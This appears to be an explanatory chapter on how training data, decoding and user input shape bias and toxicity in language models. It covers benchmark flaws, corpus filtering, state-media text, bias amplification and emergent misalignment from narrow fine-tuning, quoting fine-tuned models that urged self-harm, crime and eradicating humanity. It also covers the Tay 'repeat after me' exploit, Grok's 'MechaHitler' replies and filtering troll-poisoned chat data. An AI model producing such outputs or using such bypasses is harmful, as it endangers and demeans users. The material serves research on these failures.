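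A test can make a biased model look fair. One question in BBQ, a multiple-choice test, describes a conversation between a janitor and a scientist and asks which of them failed classes in high school. Unless the text gives the answer, the correct choice is that nobody can tell. Yahia and colleagues found that the smaller OLMo 2 models strongly preferred particular answer letters regardless of the question. Because BBQ spreads stereotyped answers evenly over the three letters, a model that always picks B would get a bias score near zero. These models did score near zero, although the sentence tests showed that they favoured stereotypes.

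Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) note in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* that studies have also found only a limited correlation between such scores and bias in practical tasks. The scores are most useful for comparing versions of the same model, and then only if the versions' scores differ by more than a change of random seed would produce.

### Retraining with a different corpus

Quite a few findings don't meet that standard. Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models from the DataDecide project, which all had the same design and were each trained on 100 billion tokens, but with a different recipe for the corpus. All 25 were biased toward stereotypes on both tests. Their CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, compared with 1.2 points for the ten Pythia models trained on identical data. If luck affects both sets of models equally, it accounts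 for (1.2 / 1.8)², or nearly half, of the variance between recipes. This is only a rough estimate, because the DataDecide models were larger than the Pythia models and had a different design.

Removing Reddit from Dolma 1.7, an open corpus, made little difference to overall scores on two bias tests. The CrowS-Pairs score went from 56.2% to 56.3% and the StereoSet score from 61.0% to 60.4%. Both changes are smaller than the scores' margins of error, which are each more than two points. Scores for gender moved closer to 50% on both tests, while scores for race rose on one and fell on the other.

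Filtering for quality had just as erratic an effect. In one experiment, keeping only the 10% of documents that a classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another, while StereoSet scores rose for both. The lowest CrowS-Pairs score, 52.0%, came from keeping only the 3% of documents that a classifier for educational text ranked highest, compared with 59.2% for the unfiltered corpus. The same filter changed the StereoSet score by only two points.

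The corpus may still affect bias despite these results. These recipes changed where the text came from, but stereotypes also appear in polite, well-written sources. A corpus without Reddit still has plenty of biographies and news reports, and the pattern of who does what in them may be much the same.

Trhlik and colleagues changed the text more selectively. They worked with a corpus of about 100 million words, mostly simple material such as children's books, subtitles and transcripts of adults talking to children. Classifiers marked 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful, and when the researchers looked at 200 of these, the vast majority really were. (Their reconstruction of the corpus behind BERT, a well-known model from 2018, had a much lower rate, in spite of containing no material chosen for children.) They then trained the same small model on several versions of the corpus:

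| Change to the corpus | Effect on bias | Effect on language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all toxic sentences | Clear fall | Slight fall |
| Delete as many harmless sentences | Smaller fall than from deleting toxic ones | Similar slight fall |
| Have Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences politely | Small fall | Slight gain |

The second row matters most. Trhlik and colleagues had found that better language models also tend to be more biased, so deleting toxic sentences might have reduced bias just by giving the model less to learn from. But deleting harmless sentences lowered the model's ability by a similar amount without reducing bias as much, so something in the toxic sentences themselves was adding to the bias.

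To explain the puzzling rewriting result, Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have added its own style and biases to the corpus. A simpler explanation may be that the instructions were to preserve the meaning. If a sentence calls a group thieves in obscene language, a faithful polite version still calls them thieves. If so, the bias came less from the rude language than from the claims the sentences made.

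This is a single small experiment on a model that fills in blanks instead of predicting the next token, which limits how far we can trust it. Chance may also have contributed to the differences in the table, because Trhlik and colleagues show repeated runs with different seeds only for another of their experiments. That experiment, which gives stronger evidence, added a copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, with the gender reversed, making the corpus about 59% larger. Bias fell with all four seeds, while duplicating an equal number of random sentences reduced it only slightly.

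### Swapping the pronouns

The most tightly controlled experiment changed only pronouns. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) had saved checkpoints and the exact order of the training data for a family of models. This let them repeat the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) with the same text in the same order, except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They did this for four models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 21% of training.

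Bias fell at every model size on both WinoBias, which tests whether a model matches pronouns to occupations according to stereotype, and the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring stereotypical pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. Since the text was otherwise identical, the pronouns must have caused the difference. Changing them did little harm to the models' general ability to predict text.

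However, the swap was crude. A model that had learned to write "she" for everybody would score about 50% on any test with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs, and would look fair without being fair. This can't fully explain the result for the largest model, which went past 50%. Biderman and colleagues also leave open whether the jumps in CrowS-Pairs scores during training reflect real changes in the model or an unreliable test.

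OLMo 2 1B picked up most of its bias in the first 7% of pretraining, and the Pythia models lost some of theirs in the last 7%. Both findings make sense if bias works like the hostile continuations in the earlier example, where upward and downward pushes cancel once the model matches its data. A bias score would then stay flat while the proportions in the corpus stay the same, and shift when they change, even late in training. If so, a stereotype learned early isn't necessarily permanent, and a developer could weaken it without starting from scratch. The Pythia experiment didn't resume training on ordinary text afterwards, so we don't know how quickly the old pattern would return.

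### Partisan and state-written text

Training text can also pass on a political slant. In 2023, Feng, Park and colleagues traced political bias from pretraining data through language models to the tasks people use them for. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites their work as evidence that left- or right-leaning training text shifts a model's behaviour. More recent research looks at governments, which can publish large amounts of free text and discourage others from publishing. The 2026 paper identified 118 million state media articles in FineWeb's web data. In some languages with little text online, such articles make up a large share of the available text, up to 17.8% for Uyghur.

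In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined China most closely. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus, for documents that shared long passages with news the state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites. The rest were elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect most of the official wording.

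Commercial models behave as one would expect if they had trained on such text. Waight and colleagues asked them the same political questions in Chinese and in English. In a blinded evaluation, nine annotators judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries with a dominant language of their own, answers in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

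But people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, whether or not the state directs them. To separate these explanations, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and random web pages from CulturaX. They then gave each version the same post-training in English.

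After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. That figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much. A model with more Chinese in its original corpus might also have shifted less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, the version trained on unscripted news called the country a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted news rejected the label and used the phrase "people's democracy". The random web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less than the scripted news did. Ordinary Chinese writing therefore probably accounts for some of the difference between languages, and government scripts for some of the rest.

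## Can a model become more biased or toxic than its data?

In the experiments so far, changing the training text usually moved the output in the same direction. But a model's outputs can also be more skewed than its training data when both are measured the same way, which is called bias amplification. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) reports that 67% of the cooking pictures in one photo collection had the label "female", but a model trained on the collection gave that label to 84% of cooking pictures.

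In 2023, Biderman and colleagues called amplification one of the best established phenomena in research on bias in deep learning. However, the studies they cited were about images, and an image classifier must assign one label to each picture. A language model produces only probabilities, and a separate step picks each word from them, so amplification in text can come from either the model or that step.

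### Picking the likeliest word

Suppose that in a corpus, "he" follows "the surgeon said that" 60% of the time and "she" follows it 40% of the time, and a base model has learned those proportions, as the training objective encourages. If the software picks words at random according to the model's probabilities, 60% of the surgeons will be men. If it always picks the most likely word, all of them will be men, so the output is more skewed than the corpus even though the model has learned its data perfectly.

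Developers often choose something in between by setting a temperature, T, which changes each probability p(x) to

p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T).

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability before rescaling them to sum to 1, which gives "he" 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. The table also shows the formula's results for the earlier 70/20/10 split between neutral, kind and hostile continuations.

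| Temperature | Surgeon is "he" | Continuation is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature makes the most common outcome even more common, so more of the surgeons are male and more of the continuations are polite. In a thread where most replies are abusive, it would make abuse more frequent. These figures are calculated as if each outcome were a single choice, but a real model picks one token at a time, so its output would match them only loosely.

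A classifier graded on accuracy also does best by always picking the most likely answer. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of female health workers in which nurses and doctors look the same. Two-thirds of the women are nurses and one-third are doctors. Calling everyone a nurse mislabels every doctor but is right two-thirds of the time. Guessing "nurse" and "doctor" in the right proportions is right only (2/3)² + (1/3)², or five-ninths, of the time.

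### Shortcuts

A model can also learn the wrong proportions in the first place. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested image classifiers on standard image collections. They randomly divided the classes into "positive" and "negative", then inverted some of the pictures, more often the negative ones. Inversion was unrelated to what a picture showed, but it was easy to spot and partly predicted the label. The classifiers consistently relied on it too much, labelling inverted pictures negative more often than the data justified.

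Classifiers with very little capacity amplified the bias strongly. Hall and colleagues suggest that such a model has to rely on whatever is easiest to recognise, which here was the inversion. Amplification fell as capacity grew, then rose again, perhaps because the larger models could use the inversion as extra evidence and become overconfident. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. When the class was easier, training at first reduced the bias.

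A language model could take the same kind of shortcut. In a long story about a surgeon called Maria, the word "surgeon" may be right next to the pronoun the model must predict, while the name is three paragraphs back. A weak model might write "he" where the corpus would nearly always have "she", which would amplify the bias at any temperature. However, Hall and colleagues didn't test language models, and Trhlik and colleagues found that better language models tend to be more biased, which suggests that extra capacity wouldn't solve the problem.

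### Training on the output of earlier models

Small distortions can compound when one model's output becomes training data for the next. Suppose each model learns its data perfectly but generates text at a temperature of 0.9, and its successor trains only on that text. After five generations, the combined effect is the same as sampling once at a temperature of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and a 60/40 split in the original data has become about 67/33.

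Taori and Hashimoto proved that fresh human data limits this process. Suppose that each round adds m examples from people and k from the latest model, and that each newly trained model overshoots its own training data by at most δ. If δ doesn't grow as the data accumulates, the total overshoot never exceeds

((m + k) / m) × δ.

The limit is 2δ when models supply half of the new examples and 5δ when they supply 80%. With no human examples, there is no limit.

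The limit is useful only if δ is small. For photos of activities that the data associated with women, about 70% of the labels were "female", but the first model predicted "female" for 90%. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% when the model labelled half of the new photos and 97% when it labelled 80%.

By contrast, when Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 on the *RealToxicityPrompts* sentences, a classifier rated 23% of the data toxic but only 14.5% of the model's completions. They then ran 13 rounds of feedback in which 80% of the new text came from the model. When the model sampled words at random, leaving out the least likely ones, toxicity was still 14.5% after the last round. When it searched for the most probable completion instead, toxic completions, which were in the minority, fell to 11.5%, but the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

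Bias can worsen when a model is trained on its own output. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on about 28,000 real biographies, then for five rounds on biographies it had generated. In one version, each new biography began with the first 30 tokens of a real one. In the other, the model was given three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one from scratch.

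| Measure | After real biographies | After 5 rounds, real openings | After 5 rounds, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap in recognising professions | 13.2 | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| Stereotypical sentence preferred (CrowS-Pairs, gender) | 57.8% | 55.6% | 58.8% |
| Bias on SOFA, another test | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 42.1% | 32.1% | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the model's general ability visibly declines. The first round supports them, since the gender gap rose to about 16 in both versions while general knowledge hardly changed in one and fell by less than two points in the other. Results after that are mixed. The gap for biographies written from scratch peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell back almost to where it started. By the fifth round that model scored no better than guessing on general knowledge, so its bias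 scores are hard to interpret. The experiment also replaced the real biographies entirely with model-written ones, so a developer who mixes in plenty of human text would be in a much better position.

### Occupations in OLMo and its corpus

None of this shows whether an ordinary language model is more biased than its corpus. To check, researchers need access to the corpus, which most companies keep secret. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used OLMo 7B and its training corpus, Dolma, both public.

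The researchers chose 220 occupations and sampled 100,000 documents for each. They looked for gendered words such as "she" or "uncle" in every sentence that named the occupation. They then gave the model 23 openings per occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and collected 50 responses to each opening under each of four decoding settings. They also tested two post-trained versions of OLMo, using questions instead of openings, for a total of over 3 million generations.

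The stereotype score measures how far an occupation's gender split is from 50/50, on average. It is 0 if every occupation is evenly split and 0.5 if every occupation is entirely one gender.

| Text | Stereotype score | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | 75/25 |
| OLMo 7B, base model | 0.35 | 85/15 |
| After post-training on example conversations | 0.21 | 71/29 |
| After further post-training on preferred answers | 0.25 | 75/25 |

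The base model's score was higher than the corpus's in 21 of 22 occupational sectors. The version in the last row scored close to the corpus, but the score doesn't show which gender is over-represented, and this version over-represented women in most occupations. In architecture and engineering, its share of women was 51 percentage points higher than in Dolma.

The rise from 0.25 to 0.35 does not establish amplification, because Thaler and colleagues measured the corpus and the outputs differently. In the corpus, they counted a sentence containing both "he" and "she" towards both genders, but they discarded any output that mentioned both.

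Discarding mixed texts can create a gap by itself. Suppose that 75% of gendered words are male in both the corpus and the output, and that each output contains two such words, chosen independently. Both words are male in 56% of texts and female in 6%, and the other 38% are mixed. After the mixed texts are discarded, 90% of the remaining texts are male, so the score rises from 0.25 to 0.40 with no change in the model. In real texts, gendered words often refer to the same person, which makes mixed texts rarer and the effect smaller. But the observed gap is also smaller than the one in this example, so discarding mixed texts could account for much of it.

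The corpus count probably adds to the gap because it includes pronouns that refer to someone other than the nurse. For example, "He married a nurse" counts as a male mention of nurses. The openings make the nurse the subject, so a pronoun that follows usually refers to the nurse. Such miscounts would blur the gender split more in the corpus than in the output.

Three of the four decoding settings also favoured more likely words. One of them, a temperature of 0.7, would turn a 75/25 choice between two words into 83/17. Thaler and colleagues found that the setting and the type of opening made little difference, explaining less than 3% of the variation in the share of women. But that share varies so much between occupations that a shift of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

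In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) used the same rule to measure gender bias in GPT-2's training data and in 250,000 texts that GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, so the two could be compared. They took three-sentence passages that mentioned a profession and counted a passage as female if it contained a word from a list of female terms and none from a list of male terms, and as male if the reverse was true. The model's text was marginally less gender-biased than the data.

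A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, found stronger links between gender and profession inside the model than the word lists had found in the training data. But the probe had learned from human judgments, so this comparison again uses two different rules for measuring bias, and the choice of rule matters a great deal. On the same Wikipedia text, nurses had a female lean of 0.37 when rated by human readers and 0.10 when measured with the word lists, on a scale that ends at 0.5.

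GPT-2 is an old model, and a prompt about plumbers may bring out stereotypes that unprompted text does not. Still, the better-matched comparison found no amplification in the text, and the comparison that did find amplification has a flaw that could produce a gap as large as the one it found. The case for amplification is much stronger when software favours the most likely words than when it samples from the model's own probabilities.

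### Bad code, hostile answers

Besides amplifying patterns in its data, a model can turn hostile on subjects that its latest training examples never mentioned. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through post-training, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. This effect is now known as emergent misalignment.

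The effect doesn't depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers to the same questions had no such effect.

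In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained each of four open models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Another model judged 17% to 35% of the answers to be misaligned. After training on good answers in the same subjects, the rate was never above 0.5%.

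Wang and colleagues attribute the jump from bad car advice to bank robbery to the many kinds of character a model learns during pretraining, including malicious ones. Training on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because that character makes the bad answers more probable, which lowers the loss. Strengthening the character also strengthens its other habits. A sneer in the context had a similar effect in the earlier example, but here the change is in the weights, so it persists when the context is friendly.

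To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features people can often interpret. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". It was more active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. They then tried steering, which means changing the activations while the model writes. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

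Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their models. Strengthening just one of these in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than any of their training sets had done, while strengthening random features had almost no effect. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, they found villains on fan sites, stories of domination and sarcastic opinion posts. The models may have learned these characters from such pages, although the search can't prove it. If so, an emergently misaligned model may be no more hostile than some of the text it was trained on, even though it is far more hostile than the examples that made it misaligned.

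Researchers still disagree about the cause. Domingues and colleagues list rival explanations, some based on the intent that the examples imply and others on the training process. The effect also varies between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before the narrow training partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single evil character takes over completely.

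### How much abuse and discrimination it causes

"Misaligned" can describe anything from insults to dangerous medical advice. Domingues and colleagues therefore scored eight behaviours separately in eight open models, each trained on 13 narrow datasets in turn. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training examples. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means every counted answer shows the behaviour. A model whose abusive answers rose from 10% to 55% would score 0.5, because that is half of the possible increase. The table gives averages for five of the models.

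| Model | Abusive content | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Part of Ministral's score may be due to damage to the model, since it also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability and became much less coherent. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so chance may have affected some results.

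The usual test can miss bias altogether. The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, yet their discrimination score was 0.18.

### When it does not happen

Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, but other training methods might have changed it more. Domingues and colleagues trained small add-on components instead of the whole model, and because of Qwen's unusual design, these components reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers.

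The share of bad examples also matters. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixes of good and bad answers and saw mild misalignment once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The "toxic persona" feature was already more active when 5% were bad. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment rate to 0.1%.

Training on human-written text has so far mostly failed to cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code from real projects and on people's wrong answers to maths problems. As long as the model stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned, and the "toxic persona" feature was not very active. Vetter and colleagues trained models on the web documents that had most strongly activated the models' features, after cleaning up the documents and pairing them with suitable questions.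 The misalignment rate never exceeded 5%, and where it was highest, the models also produced a lot of gibberish.

Training on new questions and answers that a model wrote using the same documents as inspiration raised the rate to about 10%, while the answers stayed mostly coherent. Starting from random documents gave a rate of only 4% in the same model, so the villainous content mattered. The question-and-answer form or the model-written style also mattered, but Vetter and colleagues could not tell which. They suggest that the examples may attach a character the model has already learned to the role of assistant, rather than teach it a new one. If so, a rant on a web page would be much less effective, because nothing in it suggests that an assistant is speaking.

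## What happened when chatbots learned from their users?

Chat logs differ from most web pages in that one of the speakers is the chatbot, and the other can write whatever might corrupt it. The usual example is Tay, which Microsoft launched and withdrew in March 2016. Reporters thoroughly documented Tay's racism, but it is mostly an inference that Twitter users taught it to be racist, as the popular account says they did in less than a day.

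### Sixteen hours of Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay went live on Twitter and two messaging apps on March 23, 2016, and talked like an American aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) noted on launch day that Microsoft gave few technical details, mentioning only public data, AI and material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians. The company did promise that Tay would learn, writing on its website, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk*, 2016).

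The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the campaign from threads on 4chan. The first thread about Tay appeared at 11:00 on launch day, and for nearly six hours people provoked the bot more or less at random. At about 16:50, somebody discovered that Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Instructions appeared on 4chan five minutes later. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user's attempt to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay. The bot declined to comment, so the user succeeded by telling it to repeat the remark. Tay evidently had some protection against hostile questions, but the repeating function bypassed it.

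Tay signed off shortly after midnight, and Microsoft took it offline. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), or about 100 a minute over 16 hours. Most people saw only the screenshots that others chose to post, and the coverage doesn't establish what proportion of the tweets was offensive. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) calls the percentage "troubling" but gives no figure.

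Microsoft's explanations differed. In a statement printed in The Verge, the company wrote that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" and reflected how people were talking to it. In the statement in Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, it instead blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On March 25, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised for the tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). In his post, Lee admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not acknowledge the repeating function, an omission that Exploring Possibility Space criticised.

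### Did the abuse change Tay's later replies?

A chatbot can repeat a message on command without learning anything, because the message is already in its context. Evidence that Tay learned from its users therefore has to come from offensive replies that nobody dictated. The most quoted one came in an otherwise dull conversation, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

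IEEE Spectrum presents this reply as language Tay had learned from the trolls. Exploring Possibility Space treats it as an ordinary garbled sentence from a program that drew on a large corpus and linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism. Either reading could be right, since people had argued about Hitler and atheism online for years before Tay existed, and its original data could easily have supplied the link. Only Microsoft had the logs needed to settle the question by comparing Tay's answers to the same harmless questions before and after the attack.

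The blogger at first thought that repeated text entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations, but withdrew the claim after finding no example. BuzzFeed News states as fact that Tay absorbed the abuse, but most of its examples show the repeating game or another game in which Tay captioned users' pictures, and Tay could play both without learning from users.

Tay also contradicted itself. The Verge found one reply that called Caitlyn Jenner a hero and another that denied she was a woman, and nobody had asked Tay to repeat either. These contradictions suggest that the trolls didn't teach Tay a consistent ideology. Tay could still have learned from its users, since a bot that stored messages from both friendly and hostile users would also contradict itself.

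If Tay did learn quickly, it may have done so by continually adding new data, including its exact conversations with users. Dennis Mortensen, the head of a start-up that made an AI scheduling assistant, told Wired that Tay worked this way, but he was an outsider guessing, partly from XiaoIce, Microsoft's popular chatbot in China. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) says that a version of XiaoIce came out in the United States in 2016 but doesn't name Tay. That version could have been Tay or its more cautious successor, Zo, which Microsoft released the same year.

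XiaoIce was built quite differently from a present-day assistant. Its designers, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), describe one part that retrieved candidate replies from databases, another that generated replies with a neural network, and hand-written responses for sensitive moments. They had carefully cleaned both the databases and the training data. If Tay had a similar design and added users' messages to its database as they arrived, it could have repeated an insult word for word within minutes. Whether Tay worked this way is unknown.

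Microsoft never published a full technical account of Tay, so nobody outside the company can confirm or rule out the claim that it gave extra weight to provocative messages because they drew more reactions. Abuse would have dominated the public record even if Tay had treated every message alike, because an organised group can send a great many messages and people share the worst replies. Tay also predates the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, so even a complete account of it would reveal little about how those models learn.

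### Lee Luda and Grok

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, is better documented. The start-up Scatter Lab released it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 and suspended it about three weeks later, after it expressed disgust at lesbians and made hostile remarks about other minorities. Scatter Lab had built Luda from private KakaoTalk messages that people had submitted to its apps, one of which analysed couples' conversations.

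South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab in April 2021 and described two uses of the messages. The company had trained its model on about 9.4 billion of them, from some 600,000 people. It had also put about 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database from which Luda chose its replies. So when Luda insulted lesbians, a real woman had most likely typed those words in a private chat. The model's weights affected which message Luda picked but not its wording. Deleting a message from the database would have stopped Luda from sending it again.

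In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler", mostly because of the text in its context. xAI apologised a few days later and blamed an update that had added old instructions to Grok's context but had not changed the underlying model. The instructions told Grok, among other things, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. xAI said they were active for 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts in the threads it was reading.

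xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of text instead of its model. But the explanation fits the sudden start, and it fits the experiments with GPT-2, in which the same weights produced far more abuse after toxic openings than after harmless ones. The weights can't be irrelevant, since a model has to be able to write praise of Hitler before any instruction can bring it out, and a model with firmer post-training might have refused.

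| Case | Where the words came from | What carried them |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, on the command "repeat after me" | The user giving the command | Context |
| Tay, other offensive replies | Unknown | Original data, stored conversations or context |
| Lee Luda | Private messages from before its launch | Stored conversations, with weights choosing among them |
| Grok, July 2025 | The model, echoing posts in the thread | Context, by xAI's account |

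In none of these cases is there good evidence that users' abuse changed a chatbot's weights while it was running.

### Meta's attempt to learn from the public

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with 175 billion parameters (weights) that Meta designed to learn from the public and put on a public website for adults in the United States. The paper cites Tay as a warning about hostile users. BlenderBot 3's weights stayed fixed during conversations. Meta planned to collect the conversations and train on them later in large batches, which would leave time to discard the bad ones. The bot also stored short notes on what people told it, such as that they had a black cat, and could add these to its context later.

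Many of the users' messages had to be discarded. In a companion paper, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) report that paid raters judged 31% of the human messages in a set of BlenderBot 3 conversations to be of poor quality. Of these, 42% were rude or inappropriate, or 13% of all messages.

To find out how to learn from such a crowd, Ju and colleagues built a test in which they knew who was lying. They took messages that crowdworkers had already labelled safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each simulated user. "Helpers" passed on the correct labels, while "trolls" reversed 80% of theirs. The researchers then trained a classifier on 200 of these labelled messages and tested it on 1,000 others with reliable labels. The classifier only judged messages, so the experiment is about learning to recognise abuse, not to produce it.

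The classifier's error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers. When half were trolls, about 40% of the labels were wrong and the error rate rose to 31%.

### Scoring messages and scoring users

The simplest defence checks one message at a time. It splits the training messages into several parts, trains a model on all but one part, and has that model label the messages it hasn't seen. If the model's label differs from the user's, the message is removed. After repeating this for every part, the researchers train the final classifier on the remaining messages. Removing these messages cut the error rate from 31% to 19%.

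But checking each message separately ignores the fact that trolls tend to be repeat offenders. A second method counts how often each user's labels disagree with the model's and discards everything from users above a limit. This worked less well by itself, with an error rate of 23%. Trolls in this test labelled a fifth of their messages correctly, and losing those hurt a classifier with only 200 examples to learn from. Discarding the worst users entirely and then removing suspicious messages from everyone else brought the error rate down to 12%. Even with perfect knowledge of which labels were false, it would have been 8%, because removing them leaves less to learn from.

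Ju and colleagues also tried a softer combination, which scores each message by

trust = α × f + (1 − α) × g.

Here f is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α sets how much weight the message itself gets. Suppose α is 0.5, the procedure removes messages scoring below 0.5, and a message has an f of 0.6. If the user's other messages average 0.9, the score is 0.75 and the message stays. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.4 and the procedure removes it.

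The table gives error rates for three kinds of troll, each tested as half of the users. "Random" trolls gave a random label 80% of the time. "Gaslight" trolls sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and labelled them all safe.

| Method | Helpers only | Reversing trolls | Random trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
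| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Soft combination | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

The last column shows that, against gaslight trolls, each of these filters did worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages for the model to compare them with. That can't be the full explanation, because removing suspicious users caught 63% of the false labels with almost no false alarms, yet still produced the worst classifier.

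Nobody labels ordinary chat messages, so training a chatbot to imitate its users treats every message as a good example of what to write. Ju and colleagues note that their real conversations from BlenderBot 3 resembled the gaslight case for this reason. Pretraining on web text has the same weakness.

For the real conversations, they therefore used a ready-made safety classifier in place of the missing user judgements. Paid raters had marked which of 527 messages looked like trolling. Taking the scores of a user's other messages into account identified the trolling more accurately than scoring each message alone. This supports scoring by user, but it tested only detection. Ju and colleagues didn't retrain BlenderBot 3 on the filtered messages to see whether it behaved better, and they leave open whether errors would build up over repeated rounds of training.

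### When the trolls are in the majority

All these filters treat disagreement with the crowd as a sign of bad faith, which works only while most of the crowd's labels are correct. If helpers always label correctly, the share of wrong labels is the proportion of trolls multiplied by how often they lie. With trolls who lie 80% of the time, half the labels are wrong when trolls make up 62.5% of users, and the labels then carry no information. If the proportion of trolls is any higher, a model trained on the labels learns the reverse of the correct rule, and the helpers look suspicious. Ju and colleagues tested their filters only with equal numbers of helpers and trolls, so they never reached this point. A group like Tay's attackers, who shared instructions on a message board, could reach it.

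Ilagan (2023) makes this objection in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, but did not run Ju and colleagues' filters to confirm it. The paper proposes a remedy borrowed from essay grading, where several examiners share the marking and some are stricter than others. Several users rate each message. Latent class analysis, a statistical method, then sorts the messages into two groups and estimates how often each user applies the label "safe" in each group. The method uses only the pattern of agreement among users, not the text of the messages.

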